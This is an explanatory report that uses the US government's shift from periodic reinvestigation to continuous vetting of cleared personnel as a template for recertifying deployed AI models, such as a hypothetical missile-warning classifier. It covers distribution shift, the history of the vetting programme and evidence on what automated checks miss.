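# Continuous vetting of cleared personnel as a template for recertifying deployed AI models

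## What is being compared, and why?

Continuous vetting is the US government's practice of running automated record checks on people for as long as they hold a security clearance, and following up when a check finds something a person should review. It replaced periodic reinvestigation, in which investigators repeated each cleared person's background investigation on a fixed schedule, every five to ten years. Organisations that use machine-learning models face a similar problem. They test a model, an official signs an approval, and the model then runs for years while conditions change. The comparison matters most for the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces, where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

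### What a clearance is, and why it ages

A security clearance is a formal decision that a person is eligible to see classified information, up to a stated level such as Secret or Top Secret. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how an agency opens a case, investigators gather the record, and an adjudicator weighs that record and decides. If another agency has already cleared the person, the new one may accept the earlier decision. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, but most agencies adjudicate the results for their own employees. The Director of National Intelligence sets the policy and oversees the process, which involves more than a hundred departments and agencies.

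An adjudicator predicts a person's future conduct from evidence about their past, such as debts, arrests, foreign contacts and what former colleagues remember. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs the vetting reform, gives agencies two tasks in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which are to judge whether they should trust someone and whether they should continue to. The second task exists because the file stops on the day the investigation closes, so it doesn't show that a person may later gamble, divorce, fall ill, borrow money or come to hate their employer.

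Suppose that one cleared person in a hundred develops a serious new problem each year, however long ago they were investigated. After t years, the share of people with a problem missing from their file is 1 − 0.99^t, or about 5 percent after five years and nearly 10 percent after ten. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, and the true rate surely varies with age, job and circumstance, but with any rate above zero the share rises with time since the last investigation. Under a ten-year cycle, with cases spread evenly over the calendar, the average clearance holder was five years past their last investigation. DCSA retired periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, so the government now relies mainly on record checks to keep that share from growing.

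### How a model earns its approval

The model in the running example is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories. It labels infrared recordings from a satellite as either "missile launch" or "anything else". A rocket's exhaust is very hot, so a suitable sensor in orbit can pick it up soon after ignition. Wildfires, gas flares and sunlight glinting off high cloud can also look bright in the infrared, so the classifier has to distinguish them from launches. The classifier is hypothetical, but existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technologies to detect and track possible launches, as Rana Agahi notes in a November 2026 post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

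Engineers start with recordings of past events and give each one a ground-truth label, the correct answer against which they score the model's output. For a launch, the label might come from a radar track or a government's announcement of a test. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a recording into a score between 0 and 1. During training, software runs recordings through the model a great many times, each time comparing the score with the label and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

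Nobody writes down a rule for what a launch looks like, so an inspector cannot approve the classifier by reading one and has to rely heavily on tests.

The engineers need to run those tests on recordings not used in training, because a model can get perfect results on its training data by memorising it. So they set aside some labelled recordings at the start and use this held-out data only at the end. They also choose a threshold, say 0.8, above which a score counts as a launch. The test then measures the share of real launches that the classifier catches and the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises both. If the figures are good enough, an official approves this version of the classifier for operational use with this sensor and supporting software, and it becomes a deployed model.

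### Why that approval ages too

The held-out result is a fair estimate of future performance only if the data in use resemble the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data on which its engineers trained and tested it. Formally, let P(x, y) be the probability that recording x occurs with correct answer y. Distribution shift occurs whenever P in use differs from P in the test data.

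Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), the difference can come from either factor. The recordings, x, may change, as when a new gas field starts flaring or some of the sensor's pixels fail. Or the recordings may look the same while the correct answer, y, changes. For example, a commercial firm might begin flying a rocket whose plume closely resembles that of a ballistic missile. A recording that used to indicate a missile would then often indicate a satellite launch, and a classifier with no other information would keep labeling it a missile.

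Some shift is present from the first day of use. Engineers usually put far more launches into a test set than a satellite would see among the same number of hot spots, because otherwise they would have hardly any launches to score. The base rate, which is how common the target condition is in the population being examined, is therefore much lower in use than in the test.

Performance drift is a change over time in how well a deployed model does its task, whereas shift is a change in the data. Either can occur without the other. Winter changes the background in many recordings, but the classifier may do no worse if cold ground makes a hot plume stand out more. A faulty software update can reduce performance even if the scenes being recorded stay the same.

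The two often go together, though, and it is worth seeing how they can do so when nobody has touched the model. Take some invented test results. The held-out data contain 1,000 launches, of which 900 are missiles with long-burning motors and 100 are missiles with short-burning motors, which give the sensor less time to see them. The classifier catches 99 percent of the long burns and 80 percent of the short ones:

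0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.971

The approval document therefore records a detection rate of 97.1 percent. Some years later the other country has modernised its force, and six launches in ten are short burns:

0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.876

The classifier now misses about one launch in eight, up from one in thirty-four. It still performs exactly as well on each kind of missile as it did on the day of the test, but the average miss rate that the official approved is out of date.

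An approval goes out of date more abruptly when the system is changed. An operator may retrain the classifier on newer recordings, move it to a different chip, or replace the software that cleans up the sensor's signal before it reaches the classifier. The test results then describe a system that no longer exists. The new system may well be better, but the old results cannot establish that.

Official definitions already leave room for recertification. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the current presidential directive on AI in national security, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". It defines robustness separately, to cover performance outside the intended conditions. On these definitions, a finding of reliability applies only under the given conditions, and once they no longer hold,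 it is only a record of how the system used to behave.

### Ways of renewing an approval

An operator can respond to ageing in several ways, and the terms for them are easy to blur.

Monitoring means automated checks on a model's inputs, outputs or errors while it is in use. For the infrared classifier, a monitor might track the average brightness of the background, or the number of events per day that score above 0.8. When one of these figures crosses a threshold, the monitor issues an alert, a notice that a human needs to review the matter. (The notice that a security office receives from a record check on a cleared person is also called an alert.) Only checks on errors need ground-truth labels, since an error is a mismatch between output and label. So when labels are late or missing, a monitor can show that the data have shifted but not whether performance has drifted.

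Recertification is the formal decision, based on new evidence, that a changed or ageing system may stay in use. A trigger event is a defined change or incident that obliges the operator to recertify. A replacement satellite and a test launch that the classifier missed would be obvious candidates. The trigger does not determine how much new evidence is needed. After a small software change, for example, an official might reasonably accept a few targeted tests.

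Full revalidation is much more demanding. Engineers repeat the whole test programme on fresh reference data, whether or not an alert has occurred. The data must be fresh because an unchanged model run on the old held-out recordings under the same settings will get the same score every time. That would confirm that the model's files haven't been corrupted, but not that the recordings still resemble what the satellite sees. For the missile classifier, fresh data means new recordings of real launches or convincing substitutes for them, and both are expensive.

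### Why nuclear command raises the question

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, communication links, command posts and procedures that a government uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit orders. Agahi asks how AI should fit into NC3 because the United States is modernising its system. The possible gains she lists include better processing, verification and presentation of warning information. False warnings of attack have happened before, and the time for a decision would be short because an intercontinental missile arrives in roughly half an hour. A classifier in such a system can matter without controlling any weapon if it affects what officers believe during those minutes.

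The US government requires people who work in this system to meet the standards of the Personnel Reliability Program as well as hold a clearance. The program's rules are set out in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022). According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), a certifying official starts from the clearance investigation and adds a review of personnel and health records, a check of qualifications for the post and a personal interview. Everyone selected is subject to drug testing, and those in designated command-and-control posts may also face random polygraph examinations on counterintelligence questions.

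After certification, the certifying official and others must keep the person's behaviour and performance under "frequent and consistent" observation, and medical staff must report conditions that could affect reliability. The department's underlying instruction, as excerpted in *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, a web page with commentary from The President and the Bomb, also requires that nuclear personnel "be continuously evaluated". The wording resembles "continuous evaluation", the older name for continuous vetting, but people who see the person at work do much of this evaluation, whereas continuous vetting relies on databases. If a model is to do nuclear warning work, the fair comparison is with an officer who has a clearance and is also watched by supervisors and medical staff.

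US policy is to keep a human in charge of nuclear use. In its May 2026 national report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the administration promised that a human would always stay "in the loop", both in informing a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons and in carrying it out (Arms Control Association, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, 2026). The White House memorandum of June 2026 does not mention nuclear weapons, but it requires all national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test it rigorously.

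None of this keeps AI out of early warning. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the relevant section of the 2025 defence act, describes the law in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while humans keep the final authorisation. A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 also focuses on the final step, and would essentially ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

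The age of a model's approval still matters when a human makes the final decision. The officer may catch some of the model's mistakes, particularly with radar or another independent source to consult, but cannot see a launch with the naked eye. If the classifier's detection rate has drifted from 97 percent to 88 and everyone still believes the figure in the approval document, the officer will decide how much weight to give its warnings based on a false belief about its reliability.

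The White House memorandum at least addresses the upkeep of approved systems. It gave senior defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods, including methods for the "sustainment of high-security AI systems".

Continuous vetting is an appealing template for recertifying deployed AI models because it would replace expensive, infrequent examinations with year-round checks, but monitoring can detect only some of the changes that make a certification out of date. For a model that detects missiles from satellite data, a monitor may pick up a failing sensor within hours. The operator already knows about a software update, having installed it. A new type of missile that no satellite has yet recorded leaves no trace in the incoming data. The question is therefore which assurances about a deployed model can come from continuous checks, which from recertification after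 trigger events, and which only from a scheduled full re-examination, carried out even when nothing seems wrong.

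## How did continuous vetting replace periodic reinvestigation, and how does it work?

### The fixed cycle and its backlogs

Under the old system, the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years, Secret every ten, and Confidential, the lowest level, every fifteen, according to Federal News Radio (2015). A reinvestigation repeated the record checks and could include interviews with the person and people who knew them. Between investigations, cleared people had to report their own problems, but experts told the broadcaster that many didn't.

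Agencies often missed even these dates. During the budget cuts of 2013, many temporarily stopped requesting reinvestigations. By March 2014, about 22 percent of Top Secret holders had passed the five-year mark without their agencies requesting a reinvestigation. Later that year, the government declined to extend one of its contracts for investigative fieldwork and so lost capacity. *Backlog of Personnel Security Clearance Adjudications*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), also traces the growing queue to the consequences of a 2015 data breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most background investigations.

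The government's target was to finish the fastest 90 percent of reinvestigations within 195 days. In a November 2017 audit, GAO found that the share of reviewed agencies meeting this target in at least three of the four quarters fell from 84 percent in fiscal 2012 to 22 percent in fiscal 2016. By June 2017 the main investigation bureau had about 673,000 unfinished cases, including about 183,000 reinvestigations. People could keep their access while they waited, so the actual time between investigations was often longer than the official interval.

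### The push for automated checks

Officials began trying to check records between investigations long before the backlog peaked. The Defense Department ran its first pilot tests of automated checks as early as 2002. In 2008 a government reform team told the President that it would replace periodic reinvestigation with electronic checks, yearly for some people and at least every five years for others. It expected the system to be running by late fiscal 2010, but the government missed that date and several later ones.

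In September 2013 a contractor with a Secret clearance shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. The Office of Management and Budget then spent 120 days reviewing clearance procedures and made 37 recommendations, including faster adoption of continuous evaluation. The Secretary of Defense ordered internal and independent reviews, and the independent reviewers concluded that the Defense Department "gains little to no insight into its cleared workforce" between reinvestigations. In October 2014 the department began a continuous evaluation pilot with about 100,000 clearance holders, and by December 2016 it had enrolled 500,000.

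An executive order of January 2017 required people with access to classified information to undergo continuous evaluation, under standards set by the Director of National Intelligence. Much of this was already in a 2008 order. The 2017 order added the term continuous vetting, defined as reviewing a person's background "at any time" to see whether they still meet the requirements. Continuous vetting applied to everyone who works for the executive branch, including people without clearances.

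The detailed policy followed a year later in ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 6* (2018). Under the directive, continuous evaluation "supplements" but "does not replace" scheduled reinvestigation.

In 2017, Defense Department officials objected to running continuous vetting alongside periodic reinvestigation, telling GAO that they could not afford both. New federal standards called for more frequent reinvestigation of certain clearance holders, which the department expected to cost about $1.8 billion over fiscal 2018 to 2022. Alerts from continuous vetting would add work for investigators and adjudicators, and the two systems used the same record checks.

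State Department officials accepted that dropping reinvestigation would save money, but they worried about losing relevant information, such as state and local police records that automated checks could not yet reach. The State, Justice and Homeland Security departments all planned to keep reinvestigating people, though they thought the frequency or scope might change one day. ODNI officials said they did not intend to replace reinvestigation at that time and would need about a year of data before deciding whether to alter it.

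### From supplement to substitute

ODNI's position changed within months. In March 2018, it and the other agencies leading the reform launched Trusted Workforce 2.0, which first aimed to reduce the backlog. That June, ODNI and OPM confirmed that agencies could defer some reinvestigations if they could enrol the person in continuous vetting. The Defense Security Service would screen reinvestigation requests for contractors by risk, ClearanceJobs reported in *ODNI Implements Interim Measures to Reduce Investigation Backlog*. According to DCSA, the Defense Department's adjudicators got permission in February 2019 to postpone decisions on low-risk reinvestigations, and they immediately enrolled those people in continuous evaluation.

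ODNI and OPM took the decisive step in February 2020 with a joint memorandum, *Transforming Federal Personnel Vetting* (2020). People with Secret and Top Secret investigations who were enrolled in a qualifying programme were "deemed to be in compliance" with the reinvestigation requirement. The requirement remained in force, but the two agencies had decided that continuous vetting was consistent with it, so enrolment could count as a reinvestigation. This applied only if the person's file contained nothing that called their eligibility into question. The agency running the programme also had to certify in writing that it met minimum standards, and submit to audits.

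The backlog of investigations fell from 725,000 to less than 214,000 by late January 2020. It is hard to tell how much of this drop came from doing fewer reinvestigations. Reinvestigations made up only about 27 percent of the June 2017 backlog, so cancelling them all could not alone have produced a 70 percent fall. But each deferral also kept a new case out of the queue and left investigators more time for first-time applicants. According to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2021), ODNI officials partly credited the 2018 and 2020 memoranda.

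GAO also found that ODNI still had not assessed how well continuous evaluation worked. ODNI officials had said in 2019 that they could not measure this accurately until the program was fully implemented, and in March 2021 they had no date for developing a measure. The Defense Department's own pilots had produced encouraging results, but ODNI let agencies stop reinvestigating people before it had completed the government-wide assessment it described in 2017. Cost and the backlog seem to have been major reasons for that choice.

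Automated checks were cheap. DCSA offered other agencies a basic version for $42 per person per year in fiscal 2021 and 2022. At that price, covering the Defense Department's roughly 3.6 million clearance holders would cost about $151 million a year, while the department estimated in 2017 that the extra reinvestigations would cost an average of $360 million a year. The comparison is rough because the basic version covered only three categories of data and follow-up investigations could add to the cost.

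By October 2021 DCSA had enrolled all of those 3.6 million service members, civilians and contractors, according to the Department of Defense's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Periodic reinvestigations then dwindled. The Performance Accountability Council counted 7,716 scheduled from January to March 2025, 1,364 from July to September 2025 and 73 from April to June 2026. DCSA retired its reinvestigation products at the end of June 2026 but will finish the cases that agencies had already ordered.

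### From enrolment to alert

An agency enrols a person by sending their identifying details to the computer system that runs the checks. ODNI's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2018) lists these details for its own system, including names, date and place of birth, Social Security number, fingerprints, addresses and passport information. The system keeps these details so it can repeat the checks without further action by the person. Directive 6 requires agencies to tell clearance holders about the checks and to stop checking anyone who leaves the covered workforce.

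The software searches for the person in government databases on crime, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity and current clearance status. It also searches commercial credit files and public records such as court judgments, liens and bankruptcies. The 2020 memorandum requires agencies to add their own information from sources such as security violations, internal misconduct investigations, insider-threat programmes and monitoring of activity on work computers.

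Some of these checks run only at intervals. In 2017 the Defense Department ran them daily, monthly, quarterly or annually, depending on the source. ODNI set minimum frequencies in a 2020 memorandum but redacted them in the copy it later released. If the relevant check were annual, a bankruptcy could go unnoticed for months even with the system working as designed.

Checks for new arrests are moving to a faster system called Rap Back, short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back. The FBI keeps a cleared person's fingerprints and compares them with others that enter its database. When the person's criminal record changes, such as after an arrest, the FBI sends a notice without anyone having to run a search. Fingerprints also make it much harder to confuse two people with the same name.

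Many contractors are only now joining Rap Back. DCSA (2026) scheduled the first phase to begin on 1 April 2026, for contractors whose fingerprints it had held since May 2018 or later. The next phase covers those whose prints have been on file with the FBI since June 2010 or later. Contractors with no prints on file come last, and DCSA has not yet set a date for them. Their employers may have to pay for fingerprinting.

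Most records the checks return need no action. Automated tests called business rules determine which ones produce an alert. A rule might concern the size of an unpaid debt or the seriousness of a criminal charge. Official descriptions of the system mention thresholds but give no figures. ClearanceJobs' *Background Investigations* reports that the 2020 guidance changed the thresholds for overdue debts and traffic violations, also without giving figures. The recruitment-site guide *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting* gives a misdemeanour arrest as an example of what meets a threshold.

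There is a case for keeping the figures secret, since a person who knew the debt limit could try to stay just below it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the limits are sensible.

### From alert to decision

An alert doesn't establish that anyone has done anything wrong. In the Defense Department's process, as officials described it to GAO in 2017, an analyst first checks that the record belongs to the right person, that the department did not already know about the matter, and that it is relevant to a clearance decision. If all three are true, the analyst sends a report to the person's security manager. A supervisor reviews the analyst's conclusion in every case, and serious alerts go to the front of the queue.

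The identity check matters because many databases match people by name and other personal details, which can be wrong or shared by several people. Directive 6 requires "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to verify that potentially disqualifying information concerns the right person. It also forbids agencies from taking unfavourable action based solely on information that nobody has corroborated or verified. An unconfirmed arrest record can start an inquiry, but it can't be the sole reason for revoking a clearance.

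If the facts remain unclear, investigators gather more. They might obtain court papers or ask the person to explain a debt. An adjudicator then applies the same national guidelines used for a first clearance. These cover 13 areas, and in each the adjudicator considers both the conduct that raises a concern and any circumstances that reduce it. For example, a large hospital debt that someone is paying off might worry an adjudicator less than a smaller gambling debt.

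The adjudicator may close the matter without action, attach a condition or waiver to the clearance, or suspend or revoke it. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, officials may also work with the person to deal with a problem before it grows. Someone who loses a clearance has the same review rights as under the old system.

The sequence can move quickly. On 31 July 2021 DCSA received an alert about an arrest warrant for attempted murder and other charges arising from an incident the day before. Its staff validated the alert at once and told the person's security manager and the police. The police caught the suspect, who lost access to classified information. A DCSA official explained in the Department of Defense article that the person's next reinvestigation would have been five and a half years later. A warrant is an unusually easy case, though, because it formally records a specific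 and serious accusation.

### The three stages of the new system

Agencies could not all adopt the full set of checks at the same time, so ODNI and OPM created two interim stages. The table draws on GAO and the Performance Accountability Council.

| Stage | What it includes | Effect on periodic reinvestigation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Checks on terrorism, criminal activity and clearance eligibility | Defers it | Enrolment due by 30 September 2021 |
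| 1.5 | The same three, plus foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, credit and public records, with mandatory agency information | Satisfies the requirement | Enrolment due by 30 September 2022 |
| 2.0 | Continuous vetting under the final policy | Replaces it | Expected in fiscal 2028 for national security staff |

ODNI and OPM added stage 1.25 in January 2021, after stage 1.5 already existed, having found that some agencies could not yet meet the 1.5 standard. Only five agencies met it in March 2021. At stage 1.25, the periodic reinvestigation was still required but could be deferred, while at stage 1.5, enrolment in continuous vetting satisfied the requirement. Stage 2.0 removes the requirement.

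The original plan was to reach stage 2.0 by October 2023, according to DVIDS's *DCSA Enrolls U.S. Security Clearance Holders in Continuous Vetting Program*. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts people in national security posts at stage 1.5 and expects them to move to 2.0 in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. The move depends on new functions in DCSA's computer system for background investigations. DCSA thus retired its reinvestigation products at least fifteen months before the stage meant to replace them is due to begin. Agencies at stage 1.5 already had permission to stop using those products, but the Council says delayed improvements to continuous vetting are limiting its effectiveness.

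### What still follows a schedule or an event

Under continuous vetting, cleared people must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) applies this rule to contractors and ends their periodic reinvestigations. People with Secret clearances, who used to fill in the form for a reinvestigation every ten years, now do so twice as often.

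DCSA uses the form because current information from the person makes the automated checks more effective and saves investigators time in finding people. Someone who has married, changed their name and moved to another state may be hard to match with new records if the system has only the old details. The form also comes with signed releases. It is due every five years, counted from the date of the person's last questionnaire. If no date is on file, the person has to complete a new questionnaire before enrolling.

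Cleared people must still report certain events themselves. DCSA prefers to hear about a problem from the person before an alert arrives, partly because the security manager may then be able to help. Self-reporting was weak under the old system. Bill Henderson, a former background investigator, told Federal News Radio that he had seen figures of only about 8,000 incident reports a year from a million Top Secret holders. He thought more people would come forward if they expected the government to find out anyway.

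Under ODNI's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024), continuous vetting records may also include periodic surveys of the cleared person and their supervisors, which the new investigative standards require. A supervisor may notice heavy drinking or growing hostility well before it leads to an arrest or a debt. The 2020 standards also require interviews with the cleared person, but ODNI blacked out how often they should occur. GAO's summary of those standards does not mention interviews with references, which could be part of a reinvestigation even when nothing seemed wrong.

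A serious alert can still lead to a full investigation. Until the new investigation products are available, the few remaining national security reinvestigations mainly resolve significant issues raised by continuous vetting. Alerts have also created a new queue of pending investigations, which grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. A representative of the contractor ManTech complained that unresolved alerts had delayed employees' moves to new positions and programmes, and urged DCSA to provide expected processing times (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*).

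## Does continuous vetting find what reinvestigation missed?

Continuous vetting has found serious problems years before the next reinvestigation would have. The evidence that it finds more of them overall is much weaker, because officials have mostly counted alerts and enrolments, and rarely misses. The most useful evidence comes from pilot tests the government ran before 2014, when reinvestigation was still the rule.

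### The Army pilot

The best-known result comes from the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES), an early Defense Department system for checking records between investigations. ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014) summarises a February 2014 report to the President on a pilot of 3,370 Army service members, civilian employees and contractors. The checks found unreported derogatory information, which counts against a person's eligibility, on 21.7 percent of them, or about 731 people.

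Accounts differ on what happened to those 731 people. In one, they all lost their clearances. ClearanceJobs reports that 3 percent had issues serious enough for suspension or revocation, which could mean 3 percent of the 731 or of all 3,370.

An earlier count lets us choose between these readings. Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler (2013), in *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security*, report that the Army pilot began in 2012 with a random sample of 4,000, of whom about 22 percent had security flags. By 16 May 2013 the Army had revoked 35 clearances and made 18 conditional. Three percent of 731 is only 22 people, fewer than the 35 who had already lost their clearances. Three percent of 3,370 is about 101, which is consistent with the earlier count. So roughly one flagged person in seven had their clearance suspended or revoked, and most of the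 others presumably kept theirs.

The pilot is good evidence that the Army's files were out of date. For example, 24 people had unreported, unpaid debts of more than $25,000. But reinvestigators also checked credit and criminal records, so they would probably have found many of the same problems, only later. The 21.7 percent figure is also not a yearly rate, because a first sweep picks up everything that has accumulated since each person's last investigation and later sweeps find only what is new.

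The share of people flagged also depends on which issues the software is set to report. When researchers ran ACES on Air Force personnel in 2002, it flagged 9.3 percent. More than half of the adjudicators surveyed said it flagged too many minor issues, and new financial thresholds cut the share to about 5 percent. A 2004–05 test on 12,710 cases flagged 3 percent, and adjudicators took action on 23.4 percent of those, or about 0.7 percent of all cases. The Army pilot's figure may be higher partly because it also searched social media and a commercial database of public records.

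### Tests against a full investigation

Testing whether record checks can replace an investigation requires applying both to the same people and comparing what each misses, as a 2012 pilot did with 2,494 defence contractors. An automated option identified 78 percent of issues and the traditional investigation 78.7 percent, but the automated option found 35 cases that the traditional investigation missed, and the traditional investigation found 23 that the automated option missed.

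That is a good result for automation, but the automated option still included the security questionnaire, an interview with the person and checks with local agencies. The pilot therefore tested whether record checks could replace the rest of the fieldwork, but it did not test record checks alone, which continuous vetting relies on most of the time between questionnaires.

A 2007–08 pilot at the Department of Homeland Security gives a better idea of what record checks miss. Adjudicators there completed surveys on 1,015 cases. ACES had found issues in 27 cases that previous investigations had missed, but it had missed issues in 108 initial investigations and reinvestigations. In 78 of these it had flagged the person for something else, so someone would have looked at the file anyway. It had flagged nothing about the other 30 people. Sixteen of the issues it missed among them came to light only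 in the interview. None of the 30 was denied a clearance or lost one, which suggests that adjudicators did not consider the missed issues very serious.

Neither pilot could directly count the problems that both methods missed. There is a standard way to estimate that number if the two methods work independently:

missed by both ≈ (found only by the first × found only by the second) ÷ found by both

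Suppose both methods found the same 200 cases (a figure invented for illustration) in the 2012 pilot. The estimated number of cases that both missed would be 35 × 23 ÷ 200, or about four. But the methods weren't independent, because they shared an interview, a questionnaire and many records. Someone with a clean record who lied well in the interview would have escaped both, so the true number could be far higher.

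The Defense Department research centre that developed ACES also carried out this research, and Herbig and colleagues wrote for the same centre. An independent test would be stronger evidence, though the centre's involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### Early detection and self-reporting

Officials usually defend continuous vetting with individual cases, such as the attempted-murder warrant of July 2021. Such a case proves that the system can work quickly, but not how often it does, since officials naturally publicise successes.

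For contractors in fiscal 2021, officials counted about 19,000 alerts and about 8,000 issues that people had not reported themselves.

In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) measured how often such problems went unreported. They took arrests that the Defense Department's automated checks had found in fiscal 2015 to 2017 and looked for matching incident reports in its personnel security system. Between 86 and 93 percent of the arrests had no matching report, depending on how long after the arrest they allowed for a report and how the security manager had classified the report. A report filed after six months or under an unexpected heading would count as missing, so the true rate of underreporting may be somewhat lower. Even so, the department could not rely on the person or their supervisor to report an arrest.

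The department also failed to pass on information it already had. Dickerhoof and colleagues found no matching security report for 91 to 98 percent of service members' positive drug tests, although the military's own laboratories had sent the results to commanders. They recommended feeding such data directly into the security system.

The 19,000 alerts and 8,000 unreported issues still aren't enough to calculate a detection rate, which is the number of problems found divided by the total number, including those missed. The system found about nine in ten of contractors' unreported problems if there were 9,000 that year, but only one in ten if there were 80,000.

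There is also no comparison group. Some of these people would have reported the problem themselves a little later, and in other cases the police would have told the employer. The Defense Department enrolled people in waves over seven years, so it could have measured the difference by comparing enrolled people with similar people who were still waiting. That comparison became impossible once everyone was enrolled.

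### What the official statistics measure

ODNI had not assessed the programme's performance by 2021, and its data since then have not been good enough to support an assessment. In a December 2025 audit, GAO examined 305 statistics that seven agencies had to supply for April to June 2024 and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. The sample doesn't represent every agency, but these seven report on more than 90 percent of clearance holders.

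The audit's headline figure of 86 percent is easy to misapply to continuous vetting. It refers to statistics on how long the clearance process takes, of which 36 out of 42 were inaccurate. For continuous vetting, GAO looked at two measures, and the results were at least as bad:

| Measure | Statistics examined | Inaccurate | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to adjudicate an alert | 6 | 2 | 4 |
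| Average time to remove someone's access after a validated alert | 7 | 0 | 6 |

Most of these failures were missing figures. DCSA did not report how long it took to remove someone's access because its systems did not record the time. The gap is serious because the second measure concerns alerts that indicate an imminent threat, and speed is the main selling point of continuous vetting.

Both measures cover only what happens after an alert, so even perfect data on them would not reveal missed problems. ODNI officials told GAO that, except for timeliness, they did not use the data they collect to assess progress toward their goals, but they expected new performance measures to help.

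The government's own scorecard has a similar limitation, because its main indicators are enrolment rates. For April to June 2026, the Performance Accountability Council rated its risk-management goal "Poor", which means that the goal is falling well short of its performance targets or delivery milestones. By that quarter, agencies had enrolled 78 percent of the overall population that the Council tracks, but only 54 percent of staff in "public trust" jobs, which carry responsibility without involving national security. The rating reflects slow delivery and doesn't show that the checks fail to detect problems, nor would a rise to "Good" because agencies had met their deadlines show that the checks work.

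### The estimated savings

Continuous vetting could be worth having even if it found no more than reinvestigation, because it is cheaper. *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats* (Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues, 2019), from the research organisation RAND, estimated a net saving of $27.84 billion over 25 years. The estimate assumed 5.1 million clearance holders, record checks costing $5 per person per month, and no reinvestigations.

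All of the saving comes from Top Secret clearances. The study priced a Top Secret investigation at $5,596 and assumed one every six years. Four investigations over a 25-year career cost $22,384, compared with $1,500 for 25 years of record checks. Across 1.5 million people, the difference is about $31 billion, close to the study's rounded figure of $30 billion. A Secret investigation cost only $433 and was repeated every ten years, so continuous checks would cost $2.16 billion more than reinvestigation for the 3.6 million people at that level.

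The estimate leaves out the cost of following up on people the checks flag. The net saving is about $218 per clearance holder per year. If 5 percent of holders needed an investigation each year, an average cost of about $4,400 per investigation would cancel the saving. The Army conducted special investigations on roughly 5 percent of the people in its pilot, though that was a first sweep, and later years should produce fewer. A $30 background report on everyone flagged would use up little of the saving, but a full Top Secret investigation of 5 percent of holders every year would cost more than the checks save.

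Luckey and colleagues were more cautious about effectiveness than about cost. They could not judge the overall effect of the pilots because most results were not public, and they did not assume that continuous evaluation would completely replace the existing system.

### Problems that leave no record

Luckey and colleagues point out that continuous evaluation reviews a subset of the data that investigators already reviewed, only more often. More frequent checks don't help with a problem that never enters a database. Dickerhoof and colleagues give foreign roommates and misuse of computer systems as examples of reportable matters that no operational system captured. They also note that a failure to report blackmail would be hard to identify unless a friend or confidant mentioned it during a periodic reinvestigation.

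The case of Jack Teixeira shows how much the databases can miss. Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He received a Top Secret clearance in 2021 and began sharing classified information with an online chat group in 2022. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. The Defense Department had announced in October 2021 that all its clearance holders were enrolled in continuous vetting, so Teixeira should have been enrolled the whole time he was leaking.

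His supervisors knew some of what he was doing. According to Air Force memos that prosecutors filed in court, in September 2022 colleagues saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put a note in his pocket. The next month, supervisors told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence that his job did not require. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him viewing intelligence unrelated to his work. The Air Force inspector general later concluded that some members of the unit had deliberately withheld the full details from security officials, and that he would probably have lost his access months earlier if they had reported the details properly.

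None of this behaviour would appear in a credit file or a police database. Agencies must also add information from their own security offices and computer monitoring, so the behaviour could have reached the vetting system that way, but only if someone or something inside the agency reported it. Although the failure was mainly in supervision, it is still evidence that enrolling a person in continuous vetting does not give an agency continuous knowledge of them.

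The old system probably would not have caught him in time either, because he received his clearance in 2021 and his next reinvestigation would not have been due until about 2026. An investigator who interviewed his colleagues then might have heard about the notes, but the leaks would already have been public for about three years.

### Spies whom reinvestigation missed

Supporters of continuous vetting can also reply that reinvestigation had a poor record of catching spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. The CIA reinvestigated him in 1991, and he kept his access. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied, with interruptions, from 1979 to 2001. Both agencies could interview the men's colleagues and examine their finances.

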